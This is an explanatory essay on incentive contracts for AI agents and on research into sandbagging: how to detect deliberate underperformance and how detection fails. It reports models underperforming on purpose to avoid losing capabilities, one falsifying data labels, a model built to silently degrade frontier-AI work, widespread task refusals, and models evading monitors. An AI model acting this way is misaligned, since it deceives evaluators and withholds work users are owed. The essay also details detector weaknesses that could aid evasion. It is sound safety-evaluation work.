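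When the agent's action is hidden, the best agreements in Levin's model have only two levels of pay, even if results vary continuously. The agent gets a bonus if performance is good enough and nothing extra if it isn't. When only the principal can judge performance, the parties may also have to separate after a bad judgement, even if both have kept to the agreement. The principal loses from the separation too, which removes the temptation to call good work bad. But an honest agent sometimes loses a relationship that both sides would have liked to keep.

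### Reviews over many tasks

A principal who dismisses agents after one failure dismisses many honest ones. Radner (1985), in *Repeated Principal-Agent Games with Discounting*, considered a principal who waits for more evidence, paying well for a fixed number of periods and then reviewing the agent's total results. If they are good enough, a new review period begins. If not, both parties act only in their short-run interest for a penalty phase before starting again.

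Penalties are limited in Radner's model, but reviews of results over time can still bring both sides as close as they like to the best outcome if they are patient enough. The threat is weaker if they value the future less, because the evidence takes time to collect and the penalty comes late.

Reviewing tasks in batches can greatly reduce what an honest agent loses to penalties. In the earlier example, suppose the principal reviews an agent after 20 tasks and penalises it if it has fewer than 15 successes. An honest agent, with a 90% success rate, fails the review 1.1% of the time, while an agent that never tries, with a 60% success rate, fails it 87% of the time. A penalty of 70 is enough to make trying on all 20 tasks better for the agent than trying on none. The honest agent then loses about 0.8 per review on average, compared with 20 if the principal instead imposes a penalty of 10 for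 each failure.

But an agent can also skip effort on only a few tasks. Skipping it on one task saves 3 and raises the chance of failing the review by only about 0.8 percentage points. The penalty must be about 376 to deter this, and a penalty that large raises the honest agent's average loss to 4.2 per review, which is still about a fifth of the loss from penalising every failure.

Even this larger penalty can't stop an agent from holding back once it has 15 successes, which an honest agent reaches after about 17 tasks on average. An agent that can no longer reach 15 has no reason to try either. Holmström similarly describes salespeople with monthly targets who push sales into the next month once they have met the target or are sure to miss it. Paying the same amount for every sale avoids this problem, because the next sale is always worth as much as the last. Here, that means penalising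 every failure by 10, which brings the honest agent's average loss back to 1 per task.

A principal can also keep the running total secret, so that the agent doesn't know when it can safely reduce its effort. In *Non-Recursive Dynamic Incentives*, Sugaya and Wolitzky (2025) found that such private information allows outcomes that public results do not, but that under certain conditions the gain is small. As the parties become more patient, the remaining inefficiency shrinks at much the same rate with or without private information.

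### How many tasks a review needs

The number of tasks needed for a reliable review depends on how far performance falls when an agent holds back. Suppose an honest agent succeeds on 90% of tasks. The principal accepts a 5% chance of wrongly flagging it and wants a 90% chance of flagging an agent that holds back. The test is one-sided because only low scores count against an agent.

A normally distributed score falls more than 1.645 standard deviations below its average 5% of the time, and lands more than 1.282 above it 10% of the time. The cut-off must therefore be 1.645 standard deviations below the honest average and 1.282 above the average of an agent that holds back. Since the share of successes varies less over more tasks, the number needed is approximately:

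$$n = \left(\frac{1.645\sqrt{p_H(1-p_H)} + 1.282\sqrt{p_L(1-p_L)}}{p_H - p_L}\right)^2$$

| Success rate when holding back | Tasks needed |
|---|---|
| 80% | about 102 |
| 85% | about 362 |
| 89% | about 8,000 |

With 102 tasks, the principal would flag any agent with 86 or fewer successes. Halving the gap between the two success rates roughly quadruples the number of tasks needed, so small shortfalls quickly become impractical to detect. An employee might take years to complete 8,000 comparable tasks. A fleet of AI agents could complete them much sooner, though the provider might update the model in the meantime.

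If an honest agent has a 5% chance of failing each review, it has a 46% chance of failing at least one of 12 independent reviews.

The formula assumes that the reference performance, here 90%, is known and that each task provides independent evidence. The second assumption may be wrong for AI agents. If one flaw makes a model fail every task that uses a certain file format, ten such failures provide little more evidence than one. In an extreme case where tasks come in groups of ten that all succeed or all fail together, the principal would need about 1,020 tasks instead of 102.

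### What is different about AI agents

The hidden-action model assumes that the principal knows a great deal. In *Micro-level dynamics in hidden action situations with limited information*, Leitner and Wall (2021) list what the principal is assumed to know, including what the agent could do, how effort and luck produce results, how likely each kind of luck is, what the agent wants and what it could earn elsewhere. The 0.9, the 0.6 and the 3 in the example come from this knowledge.

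Leitner and Wall simulated principals who had to learn some of this as they went along. The principals struggled to find the right incentives, and agents sometimes worked harder than was best. Reinwald, Leitner and Wall (2021), in *Limited intelligence and performance-based compensation*, gave both sides limited memories, and the two sides did not find the best way of sharing the proceeds. The principals did almost as well with less information and memory, but the agents' gains depended heavily on these limits.

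When the figures are available, the theory can produce usable contracts for AI work. Immorlica and Talgam-Cohen describe an experiment on a provider that can secretly choose among the OpenAI models GPT-3.5, GPT-4o mini and GPT-4o. The contract that best encourages it to use GPT-4o first checks the answer's length, which costs nothing, and pays $0.03 for a long answer without further checks. If the answer is short, the contract requires a costly comparison with another model's answer and pays $0.47 if the result is favourable. This left the user 14% better off than the best simpler contract, which paid by length alone.

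The researchers knew from existing benchmark data how often each model gave long answers and how often it gave good ones. A buyer using a new model has no such data, and old data may become useless when the provider updates the model. The calculation also assumes that the provider chooses whichever model earns it the most.

The cost of effort is hard to know and can change quickly. Immorlica and Talgam-Cohen discuss a decline in the performance of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, on complex engineering tasks. Its creator, Boris Cherny, attributed the decline to two design changes, which let the model decide how long to think and set its default effort to a middle level. Immorlica and Talgam-Cohen interpret the changes as making the agent more economical for the provider's benefit, which would mean that the company set the level of effort.

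An AI agent's preferences may also be unstable and have little to do with money. Immorlica and Talgam-Cohen note that an agent can inherit contradictory goals from different sources, and that some agents have hidden their abilities to avoid pursuing the user's goal. Suppose such an agent has a reason to hold back that is worth 30 to it on each task, on top of the 3 it saves in effort. In the 60% row, the penalty would have to be 110, and a principal who set it at 10 to deter laziness would see no improvement. Further training could also change the agent's goals, making a well-chosen penalty too weak or needlessly harsh.

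Immorlica and Talgam-Cohen expect the assumption that agents are rational to become more accurate as AI improves, and they recommend paying for results. They point out that charging by the token rewards long-winded answers, while a fixed subscription rewards saving on computation. Amazon's guidance for businesses suggests paying an AI recruiter for each suitable candidate it screens and each successful hire. But if a few companies dominate the market, only large customers may be able to negotiate such terms.

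Even a customer who can set the terms needs to know how often the agent succeeds without effort. In the example, the penalty needed is 10 if that rate is 60% and 60 if it is 85%. To measure the rate, the customer would have to observe the agent holding back and know that it was doing so, because tests in which the agent tries will not reveal it.

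## Do AI systems hold back, and do their results give it away?

Researchers can be sure that an AI model is holding back when they caused it. They tell the model to do badly, or train it to, and compare its score with its normal one. These experiments show that models can underperform deliberately, but there is much less evidence that current models do so unprompted. Several tests can detect crude sandbagging from a model's answers alone, but they tend to miss a model that makes the same mistakes as a weaker one.

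### Underperforming on instruction

Van der Weij, Hofstätter and colleagues (2024), in *AI Sandbagging*, prompted leading models of the time, such as GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, to do badly on tests of dangerous capabilities, and the models did so while keeping up their scores on harmless tests. The researchers also got models to aim for particular scores.

Newer models don't necessarily hit a target level of performance when told to underperform. In *Can We Make an LLM Dumber, or Is It Just Playing Dumb?*, Gan, Liang and colleagues (2026) asked two of them to answer four-option reasoning questions at a set percentage of their ability.

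| Requested level | Claude Opus 5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| No request | 96.8% | 97.6% |
| 80% of ability | 98.0% | 96.8% |
| 60% of ability | 98.0% | 91.6% |
| 40% of ability | 22.4% | 12.8% |
| Lowest score at any level | 1.2% | 1.2% |

Both models' scores barely changed when Gan and colleagues made milder requests, then fell much further than requested. A model that misses its target this badly would be easy to spot, but other models may hit their targets more closely. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report for a model released in September, states that Astra could underperform on request without alerting even monitors built to catch sandbagging.

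### Underperformance that someone built in

Van der Weij and colleagues fine-tuned models to hide specific capabilities unless the prompt contained a password. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) describes a UK contest between teams that hid sandbagging and teams that looked for it. Models trained to imitate weaker ones evaded detection.

Developers may also reduce a model's performance for their own reasons. In June 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 with safeguards for requests about building frontier language models. *Claude Fable 5 silently degrades its own performance on frontier AI work*, a critical commentary, quotes the original description, in which the model would reduce its own effectiveness without the user seeing this. Two days after publication, Anthropic's system card for Claude Fable 5 (2026) carried a note that the company had changed how these safeguards behave.

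Under the original design, a customer could have received poor work from a model capable of better, with no sign of the cause. The company would have decided that the model should hold back, so a penalty aimed at the model's motives would not have held the company responsible.

### Underperformance that nobody asked for

In *Frontier Models are Capable of In-context Scheming* (2024), Alexander Meinke and colleagues at Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deception, reported a different kind of case, in which nobody told the models to do badly. Some of the models gave wrong answers on purpose after they came across a document saying that a high score in arithmetic would lead the developer to remove some of their abilities.

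*Systematic Sandbagging Evaluations on Claude 3.5 Sonnet*, a follow-up project, varied the consequences of doing well. The model scored 18–24% when a high score threatened to limit its autonomy or capabilities, and 96–97% when a high score would improve its capabilities.

The wording of the threat matters too. Chaudhary (2026), in *Finding Ceiling of Evaluation-Awareness*, gave models a file stating that any model scoring above 50% would have abilities removed. This plain warning had little effect. Chaudhary then had another AI model rewrite the file, for up to ten rounds, to make the threat more persuasive. For comparison, the models also took each test with a file that attached the threat to low scores instead.

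| Test and model | Threat against low scores | Plain threat against high scores | Rewritten threat against high scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic, GPT-4o-mini | 97.8% | 97.8% | 4.0% |
| Arithmetic, Claude-3.5-Haiku | 99.8% | 99.7% | 26.5% |
| Arithmetic, Llama-3.3-70B | 98.2% | 93.8% | 8.3% |
| Code, GPT-4o-mini | 82.9% | 87.8% | 54.9% |
| Code, Claude-3.5-Haiku | 87.2% | 86.6% | 86.6% |
| Code, Llama-3.3-70B | 86.6% | 86.0% | 0.0% |

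The rewriting kept whichever file lowered scores most, so these figures show a worst case, not how often the models would underperform in ordinary use. All three models are also well behind current ones.

Chaudhary also checked whether the models did what they planned, using a keyword search and another AI model to detect an intention to underperform in the reasoning each model wrote before answering. On arithmetic, nearly every such plan led to a wrong answer. On code, GPT-4o-mini planned specific bugs but then submitted correct code on 63% of the problems it could normally solve, while Llama-3.3-70B carried out every planned failure.

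The gap was even wider on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. On 78% of the questions it could normally answer, GPT-4o-mini stated an intention to fail and then gave the right answer. Someone who saw only the results would find no shortfall to penalise in these cases.

Reports on recent models contain little sign of unprompted sandbagging. Anthropic says its monitoring found none in Claude Mythos 5.1. According to OpenAI, the British government's AI Security Institute had Astra help with safety research in a simulated AI company and found no unprompted sabotage.

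Apollo Research found that Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs of a simulated study of AI welfare. Its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, had done so in 36 of 100. Astra falsified no labels in 20,000 further runs whose prompts included an explanation of the harm that inaccurate data would cause. A model that falsifies labels delivers worse work than it could, as in sandbagging, but its aim need not be to look incapable.

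Apollo gave the low rates little weight, partly because Astra so often suspected it was being tested. Anthropic examined transcripts as well as scores. According to *Sandbagging*, a summary of its methods, the company had another model grade 1,000 transcripts from the earlier Claude Mythos Preview for signs of refusal or deliberate inaccuracy. OpenAI acknowledges that a model's actions alone may not show whether it failed on purpose.

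### Scoring worse than a guesser

A score well below chance, though, is strong evidence of hidden knowledge. Clinicians who suspect a patient of feigning memory loss can use a multiple-choice test on which a patient who remembers nothing should still get a predictable share right by guessing. A patient who does much worse than that has probably recognised some right answers and avoided them.

On a test of 100 questions with four options each, someone who guesses at random gets about 25 right, with a standard deviation of $\sqrt{100 \times 0.25 \times 0.75} \approx 4.3$. A score of 10 is about three and a half standard deviations below that. A guesser would score 10 or lower only about once in 7,300 tests.

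The score can even suggest how much the person knows. Suppose they know the answers to $K$ questions, avoid all of them and guess on the rest. Their expected score is then:

$$\frac{100 - K}{4}$$

This equals 10 when $K$ is 60. At full effort, the same person would get those 60 questions right and about 10 more by guessing, for a score of 70. The test can therefore be used to estimate the person's full-effort score, which is possible with few other tests of results.

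The scores of 1.2% in the throttling study can be used to check this calculation. A model with that score should get about 96.4% at full effort, and Claude Opus 5 got 96.8%. But the estimate can be far too high, because a test-taker who doesn't know the right answer may still recognise a wrong one.

A score well below chance does not always prove knowledge. If option A is correct for only 10 of the 100 questions, someone who ticks A every time scores 10 without reading anything. Gan and colleagues give the general rule. If $p_c$ is the share of questions for which option $c$ is correct, and $q_c$ is the share of answers that go to option $c$, then anyone whose choices are unrelated to the correct answers has an expected score of:

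$$\sum_c p_c q_c$$

This can't be lower than the smallest $p_c$, so that is the floor to compare a score with. Trick questions also need care, because a common misconception can lead an honest person to choose the same wrong option repeatedly.

Even a valid below-chance score doesn't show why a model underperformed. The two models that scored 1.2% were following an instruction. A score at or above chance doesn't show that a model tried its best, since it can hold back a great deal and still do better than guessing. *Below-Chance Blindness* notes that even among people who feign illness, few score below chance, so clinicians combine several tests.

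### Small models with favourite letters

*Below-Chance Blindness*, published in April 2026 by Jon-Paul Cacioli, an independent researcher, tried this test on three small language models. Each model answered 500 questions in each of four subjects. The questions had ten options, so guessing would get about 10% right. Cacioli told the models to underperform deliberately, as if they were much weaker.

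None of the 12 combinations of model and subject scored below chance, and the lowest score was 15.6%. Two models, Qwen-2.5-7B and Phi-3.5-mini, largely ignored the instruction. The third, Llama-3-8B, did get worse, but by favouring certain positions in the list. It chose option E or F 58% of the time, whether or not the option was right.

When Cacioli asked for the least likely answer instead, Qwen and Phi fell well below chance. Qwen got only 2.4% of the economics questions right. From that score, the earlier formula gives an estimated full-effort score of about 78%, but Qwen's normal score was 55%. The gap illustrates how much easier it can be to find a wrong answer than the right one. Both models could avoid correct answers, but they did not do so when told to underperform.

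The test makers may have tended to put tempting wrong answers at E and F, which might have explained Llama's preference. To test this, Cacioli (2026), in *Option-Order Randomisation Reveals a Distributional Position Attractor in Prompted Sandbagging*, shuffled the options in 2,000 questions. Llama chose E for 51.2% of questions in the original order and 49.9% in the new one.

This made Llama's score depend on the position of the right answer. When the options were reordered, it got 72.1% right with the answer at E and 4.3% with the answer at A. Its normal score was 38.0%, so the instruction to do badly made it do much better when the answer was at E.

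The preference shows up reliably only in the totals. On single questions, Llama chose the same letter before and after the move 37.3% of the time, below the 50% that Cacioli had set in advance as proof that it was following position.

*Instruction Complexity Induces Positional Collapse in Adversarial LLM Evaluation* (2026) borrows a practice from psychological testing, where examiners check that a person was responding to the questions before they interpret the score. If a model picks the same letter for half of its answers, an evaluator shouldn't treat its score as a measure of ability.

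It is too early to treat the same pattern as proof of sandbagging. Cacioli found it in one small model with one explicit instruction, and doesn't know how often other stressful prompts would produce it in a model that was trying. Larger models may also underperform differently. Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored below chance on request, which a fixed preference for one answer letter could not have produced.

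### Do the mistakes look like a weaker model's?

Gan and colleagues asked whether a model that has learned to score lower also fails in the same way as a model that is really weaker. They trained a small add-on for Qwen3.5-4B on the answers of a smaller model, Qwen3-1.7B, and adjusted the add-on's strength to control how far the score fell. On multiple-choice reasoning, the resulting score was on average within 1.9 percentage points of the target.

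The throttled model's mistakes revealed that it was holding back. When Gan and colleagues lowered its accuracy to match a smaller model's, the throttled model's most common answer letter had a 46% share, against 27% for the smaller model. At the most extreme setting, 97% of the throttled model's new errors were the letter D. Two Llama models given the same training settled on A.

The throttled model also failed different questions from the smaller model. It solved 41% of the hardest third, while the smaller model solved 15%. Since the two had the same overall accuracy, the throttled model must have failed more of the easier questions.

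Reading the mistakes one by one would not have revealed this. Two people sorted 740 transcripts by type of error, such as a miscalculation or a misunderstanding, and found that on reasoning questions the two models made the same kinds of mistakes in the same proportions. On tasks that required calling a software tool, even the detailed error statistics were close to the smaller model's. These tasks have no answer letters to favour, and they are more like an agent's work than a multiple-choice test is. Gan and colleagues tested this successfully in only one family of models, and they warn that their statistical checks are weaker against an opponent who knows about them.

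Evaluators can look for unusual patterns of difficulty without a smaller model to compare. Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, used a method that examiners developed for human tests. It assumes that a test-taker with ability $\theta$ passes a question with probability:

$$P = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-a(\theta - b)}}$$

Here $b$ is the question's difficulty and $a$ is how sharply it separates strong test-takers from weak ones. Suppose a test has ten easy questions ($b = -1$) and ten hard ones ($b = 1$), all with $a = 2$. A test-taker of average ability ($\theta = 0$) should pass about nine easy questions and one hard one. Someone who passes five of each gets the same total of ten, but the chance that an average test-taker would pass five or fewer easy questions and five or more hard ones is about 1 in 77,000.

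Fonseca Rivera and colleagues estimated the difficulty of thousands of questions from the answers of up to 192 models. They then instructed models to behave with "maximum caution" on a test of whether models refuse harmful requests. The method caught at least 80% of the cases where a model behaved this way only on some questions, such as those in one category of harm, and wrongly flagged 10% of ordinary models.

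If 5 models in 100 were sandbagging selectively, an evaluator using this method would catch about 4 of them and also flag 9 or 10 that weren't. That error rate is acceptable if a flag leads only to a second look, but not if it leads straight to a penalty.

The method largely missed models that changed their behaviour on every question. The answers of such a model show the same pattern as those of a different, ordinary model, just as an agent with an ability of 90 that works at two-thirds effort can pass for one with an ability of 60. To catch it, the evaluator needs an earlier estimate of the same model's ability. The experiment also tested models that tried to appear safer, so its detection rates may not apply to models that hide what they can do.

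### Asking the same question twice

An employee who underperforms to avoid extra work has to decide each time which tasks to do badly, and may choose differently when the same task comes up again, whereas a colleague who can't do the work will keep having trouble with the same things. *Same Question, Different Lies* (2026) uses this difference to look for sandbagging. It puts each question to a model in several wordings, converts the answers into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, and measures how far apart they are. Large differences count as a sign of sandbagging.

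The method needs no access to the model's inner workings and no training examples of sandbagging. According to the paper, it detected a signal where other output-based tests failed, both in models told to underperform and in those trained to.

How well the test for inconsistency separates sandbagging from ignorance depends on whether ignorant models answer consistently. A model that doesn't know an answer may guess, and its guesses may change with the wording. But a model that always picks E would look consistent as long as the options stay in the same order. Llama-3-8B came close to doing this, so the test for favourite letters and the test for inconsistency may each catch models that the other misses.

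*Playing Dumb* presented each of a set of biosecurity questions in two forms, one that looked like part of a formal evaluation and one that looked like a casual query from a user. When leading models were told to sandbag, their accuracy on the two forms differed by more than 50%. Accuracy on the casual form provides the reference performance. A large gap is hard to explain by low ability, because the model answered the same questions correctly in the casual form.

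Tests like these need careful controls. In *When Lie Detectors Learn Model Identity*, Lin, Bernabeu-Perez and colleagues examined detectors that judge whether a text is deceptive from its numerical representation. The detectors caught 89% of sandbagging when the honest and dishonest answers came from a mixture of models, but only 2% when both came from the same model, because they had learned to recognise which model wrote an answer. Lin and colleagues also found that AI monitors tended to rate wrong answers as more suspicious, which would count against models that were simply weak.

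### A simulated agent with something to lose

All these tests look for odd mistakes. Joel Dyer and colleagues asked how a perfectly rational agent would hold back, and whether evaluators could still recognise this from its scores. In *Sandbagging in a Simple Survival Bandit Problem*, an agent takes 50 tests of dangerous ability and gets between 0 and 90 points on each, with more points meaning more danger. The evaluators withdraw the agent if its total reaches a limit. Otherwise they release it, and it can do as it likes for a further period.

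The agent prefers dangerous actions but knows the rules. With a limit of 1,000 points, its best plan is to choose the most dangerous action for roughly the first five to ten tests and then mix in much safer ones. With a limit of 200, it has to start choosing the safest action sooner and choose it more often.

Dyer and colleagues then compared how likely a sequence of scores would be under this plan with how likely it would be under honest incompetence, which they modelled as an agent that always takes the safest action. The comparison separated the two almost perfectly with a limit of 500, but with a limit of 100 it became almost useless once the agent expected 100 rounds of freedom after release. A limit this strict leaves a rational agent little choice but to behave like an incompetent one throughout.

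Under the strictest limit, 100 points, evaluators would also withdraw more than half of the agents that are incompetent but harmless. By the paper's figures, such an agent averages 2.4 points per test, or 120 over all 50, and would reach the limit by bad luck about 55% of the time. Evaluators would learn almost nothing about which of the other agents were pretending.

Dyer and colleagues used simulated agents with five possible actions, not language models, and their test relied on knowing exactly how a sandbagging agent would behave, which a real evaluator would have to guess. They add that an advanced agent might anticipate the test and change its plan. Their result is still a useful warning about incentives, because evaluators learn less from a low score when the response to a high score is harsher.

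### When nobody knows what full effort looks like

In nearly all of these experiments, the researchers knew what the model could do. *Propensities Please* makes this a formal requirement. It first tests the model on each question in a plain setting and keeps only the questions the model answers correctly. It then repeats those questions with a note presenting them as part of a test of dangerous abilities. A question counts as sandbagged only if the model now answers it incorrectly and another model, reading the full transcript, judges the mistake deliberate.

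An evaluator with a new model may have no such record. Comparing the model with people used to be a rough substitute. If a skilled programmer could finish a task in an hour and a model couldn't finish it at all, the evaluator could at least see the shortfall, whatever its cause. That comparison is becoming less useful. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026) that models usually match or beat the skilled people it tested on coding and optimisation tasks.

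Suppose the best human expert makes a program run three times as fast, and a model makes it run four times as fast. The human result sets only a minimum, and nobody knows whether the model could have made the program five or ten times as fast. Unlike a test with right and wrong answers, where the maximum score is 100%, an optimisation task may have no known best result.

Older models are also poor baselines for judging whether a new model is holding back. METR measures progress by the length of task a model can complete with a 50% success rate, where length is the time a skilled human would need. It found that this length was doubling about every 3.6 months, or growing about tenfold in a year. At that rate, a new model could hold back a great deal and still look like an improvement on last year's.

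Comparing a model with other current models avoids this problem, and a pea plant may similarly compare each nodule with the others on its roots. But the plant only needs to find the better nodules, while a safety evaluator needs to know what a model can do at its best. If all the leading models held back on the same tests, the comparison would miss the shortfall.

Evaluators can sometimes set an upper limit instead. *GPT-6 Astra*, an analysis of the system card, reports that OpenAI counts refusals as successes in some tests of dangerous ability. If a model passes 50 of 100 tasks, fails 20 and refuses 30, it can do between 50 and 80 of them, provided it really tried the 20 it failed. If it failed some of those on purpose, even the upper limit would be too low.

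Refusals can also make ordinary scores hard to interpret. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that Claude Fable 5 refused about 35% of the tasks in Agents' Last Exam, a test of long computer tasks, and handed some work to the older Claude Opus 4.8 partway through. The evaluators had to report separate results for the tasks that Fable 5 completed alone.

The best remaining reference is the model's own performance when it has no reason to hold back. *Propensities Please* and *Playing Dumb* use this comparison, which works only if the model doesn't suspect that the plain or casual question is also a test. At its highest reasoning setting, Astra wrote in 50.6% of Apollo's samples that it might be in an evaluation.

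## What does evidence beyond the results add?

An evaluator who doubts a model's scores can learn more by training the model, examining its internal calculations, or checking how much computation and work went into its answers. But when researchers tested several such methods blind, they found it much easier to make a model stop underperforming than to prove that it had been doing so.

### Five models and two teams

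Researchers from the UK's AI Security Institute, the research organisation FAR.AI and Anthropic ran the test as a game, reported in December 2025 in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*. A red team supplied five models: two it had trained to underperform unless the prompt contained a password, and three benign ones. A blue team of three or four people, who didn't know how the red team had made the models, had to work out which ones were sandbagging and on which tests.

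A sandbagging model had to score at least 10 percentage points higher with the password than without it on at least one test, which proved that it had the ability. Benign models could score at most 5 points below the original models. The organisers therefore had the reference performance that a real evaluator lacks, and they kept it from the blue team.

The tests covered reasoning, coding, graduate-level science, hacking puzzles and tic-tac-toe. For comparison, the blue team also had a smaller model that it knew to be honest. The team spent up to 160 person-hours reading transcripts, trying different prompts and examining the models' internal calculations. It then had 80 more person-hours, when it was allowed to train the models.

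| Model | What it was doing | Blue team's confidence in sandbagging, without training | Confidence with training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Sandbagging on many tests | 25% | 96% |
| Oak | Sandbagging on hacking only | 93% | 49% |
| Baobab | Its best | 92% | 92% |
| Maple | Its best | 91% | 49% |
| Yew | Its best | 95% | 95% |

Without training, the blue team classified only Oak correctly. It flagged all three benign models as sandbaggers and recommended Cedar, a sandbagger, as the only one fit to deploy. With training, it was right about Cedar and Maple but wrongly judged Oak benign, so it got two out of five right, one fewer than if it had called every model benign. The team probably overstated its confidence, because the rules required at least 90% confidence on each sandbagger to win.

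Yew shows how a wrong reference performance can make an honest model look guilty. Yew was a copy of the small honest model that the blue team already had, with extra layers that only made it look bigger. The team expected a bigger model to do better, so it found Yew's ordinary mistakes suspicious. Baobab scored 49.9% on the science questions, well above the small model's 30%. An AI tool the team used to read transcripts suggested that a score so close to 50% might be deliberate.

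Changing the prompt was no more reliable. The blue team expected this to help a sandbagging model most, but some benign models improved more than Cedar did, even with prompts unrelated to the task.

The team had done better in an earlier practice game with simpler models, where it caught one of the two sandbaggers by reading transcripts and accused no benign models. The sandbagger it caught sometimes made obviously deliberate mistakes, so reading an agent's work can still expose clumsy sandbagging.

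### What one worked solution can do

Once the rules allowed training, the blue team trained each suspect model repeatedly on a single correct solution from a stronger model. This is a form of elicitation, which means prompting or training a model so that it shows its full ability. The team expected the example to help a model that could already do the task much more than a model that still had to learn it.

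One example from a test was enough to restore both sandbagging models' full performance on it. The blue team ran out of time before trying this on the hacking puzzles, the only test on which Oak held back. When the organisers tried it after the game, Oak's score rose by about 35 percentage points.

But the gain was a poor guide to how much a model had withheld. The password raised Oak's score by only 13 points, so about 22 of the 35 points gained came from something other than undoing the sandbagging. Benign models also gained. Baobab improved by 10 points on the science questions, and the team continued to accuse it. On tic-tac-toe, most models could reach nearly 100% by copying the moves in the example, because their opponent always played the same way.

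Training can raise a model's effort, its ability or both, so a higher score afterwards proves that the model can now do better, but not that it was holding back before.

For some purposes, it doesn't matter why a model underperforms. An evaluator who wants to know whether a model could help with a cyberattack can train every model, honest or not, and use the higher score. The AI Security Institute's *Auditing games for sandbagging detection* makes this case for training, but adds that detection still matters because sandbagging could be a sign of other deceptive behaviour. Anyone who wants to penalise sandbagging also needs proof that the model held back. Treating a 10-point gain from training as proof would have wrongly penalised Baobab, an honest model.

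Training on one test doesn't always restore performance on another. A worked science solution raised Cedar's hacking score by 17 points, but training Oak on reasoning or coding didn't improve its hacking score. This matters for open-ended work such as research, where an evaluator may have no correct solution to train on.

Even when training on other tasks does help, the benefit may not extend to every model that sandbags. *An empirical study of methods for SFTing opaque reasoning* tested training methods on gpt-oss-20b, an open model prompted to sandbag on difficult maths problems and nothing else. The training used only other tasks. Some of the methods restored the model's maths performance, but they did so by weakening its tendency to follow the instructions in its prompt, including the one to sandbag. The training had not made the model averse to sandbagging, so it might do little for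 a model that underperforms for reasons of its own.

Training can also fail to recover most of a hidden ability. In *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities*, Le, Tan and Williams-King (2026) tested eleven models that underperformed without a password. Training recovered 90–103% of the difference between their locked and unlocked scores. But on another model, with a lock designed to resist elicitation, neither training nor the other methods tested recovered more than 19%, although the model still performed well with the password. An evaluator who saw no improvement after training could have wrongly concluded that the model lacked the ability.

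The game's organisers warn that the sandbagging in their models was artificial. They trained it in directly, but a real sandbagging model might have to reason about when and how to underperform. Such a model could be easier to catch if it reasons in writing, or harder if it adapts to resist training. In an informal summary, Taylor and Bloom, two of the organisers, add that their models probably had no concept of themselves as sandbagging.

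Both sandbaggers in the main game also came from one base model, Llama-3.3-70B, and every test had clear-cut answers. The results are better evidence of how each method can go wrong than of its detection rate, because ten models across the two games and a single blue team are too few to estimate one.

### What a probe measures

The blue team also looked inside the models. A language model represents each token as a long list of numbers, called activations, which it updates layer by layer. A linear probe multiplies each activation by a fixed weight and adds up the results:

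$$s = w_1h_1 + w_2h_2 + \dots + w_nh_n$$

Here $h_1$ to $h_n$ are the activations, $w_1$ to $w_n$ are the weights, and a high $s$ counts as a sign of deception. To find the weights, the team told each model to play an honest or a dishonest character, followed this with true or false statements, and chose the weights that best separated the two cases. The probe therefore measures how much a model's internal state resembles its state when playing a dishonest character, not how much effort the model makes.

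Cedar's probe scores were high on many tests and lower when the organisers gave it the password. The probes had picked out Cedar even though its transcripts looked innocent, but the blue team didn't trust the probes enough to act on this.

The team had some reason for caution, because the probes also gave false positives. Baobab had a harmless habit of using double negatives and repeating the options in multiple-choice questions, and its probe reacted strongly to both. Repeating the options meant writing out several false statements, which may be why Baobab's activations resembled those from the dishonest examples. The team could see which words triggered the probe but had no clean way to correct for them.

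Maple's false alarm came from a poor comparison. Its probe scores looked high against the small set of ordinary conversations the team used, but the difference disappeared when the organisers later used a larger and more varied set.

The team avoided another mistake by checking the probes beforehand. It told each model to underperform and looked at whether the probe score rose as the test score fell. Oak's probe score did not rise, so the team ignored that probe.

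Even a probe that separates honest and dishonest cases well may be hard to use. *AgentDecept* (2026) tested one on records of AI agents at work. Given one case with falsification and one without, the probe would rank them correctly about 98% of the time. But with the threshold set to flag only 2% of innocent steps, it caught 56.8% of the runs that contained falsification, and at 1% it caught 18.9%.

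Those false alarms add up over a long task. If each of an honest agent's 50 steps has an independent 2% chance of raising an alarm, the chance of at least one is 64%. The probe also read the activations of GLM-4.7-Flash, an open model, as it processed records of work by Google's Gemini. This lets outsiders use a probe on a closed model's work, but the probe measures GLM's processing of the record rather than what happened inside Gemini.

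A probe made for one kind of sandbagging may be useless for another. Le and colleagues fitted a probe to sandbagging on school science questions, and it almost perfectly detected the same kind of sandbagging on questions about hazardous knowledge. But when they transferred probes between models that sandbagged because of a prompt and models that sandbagged because of training, the probes did slightly worse than chance on average, with results ranging from always right to always wrong.

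*Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) also notes that probes vary between models and generalise poorly across types of deception. *Telling FIBS* (2026) uses a more complex probe that combines activations from every layer and token position, partly because different forms of deception may look different inside a model.

### Noise and more precise changes

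In 2024, Cameron Tice and colleagues proposed a simpler way to expose sandbagging, by adding random noise to a model's weights, the numbers set during training. The noise usually lowers the score of a model that isn't sandbagging, but if a model is sandbagging, the noise may disrupt whatever is holding its performance down and raise its score. Their measure was the model's best accuracy at any noise level divided by its accuracy without noise.

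Later tests were less encouraging. The organisers of the auditing game had seen noise roughly double the scores of models prompted to sandbag. On the game's trained sandbaggers, noise raised scores by an average of only 9% on tasks where the models held back (an accuracy of 50% would rise to about 55%), compared with 4% on tasks where they performed well. Some improvement is also likely by chance when the best of several noisy scores is used. On the eleven locked models that Le and colleagues tested, noise recovered at most 3% of the missing performance.

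More precise changes worked much better. Le and colleagues compared each model's activations when it answered honestly and when it sandbagged, then, at a few layers, set the part that differed to its honest value. This recovered 94–101% of the missing performance on the same eleven models, without any training.

*A Causal Model for Locating and Unlocking Sandbagging in Model Organisms* (Tan, Le and Williams-King, 2026) examines why the choice of layer matters. In its account, early layers produce a signal to sandbag, and a later layer uses that signal to settle the answer. Removing the signal too early fails because another layer can produce it again, and removing it too late fails because the answer is already settled. A change at a single well-chosen layer restored performance in 28 of 33 runs, but on the lock designed to resist elicitation, it failed at every layer.

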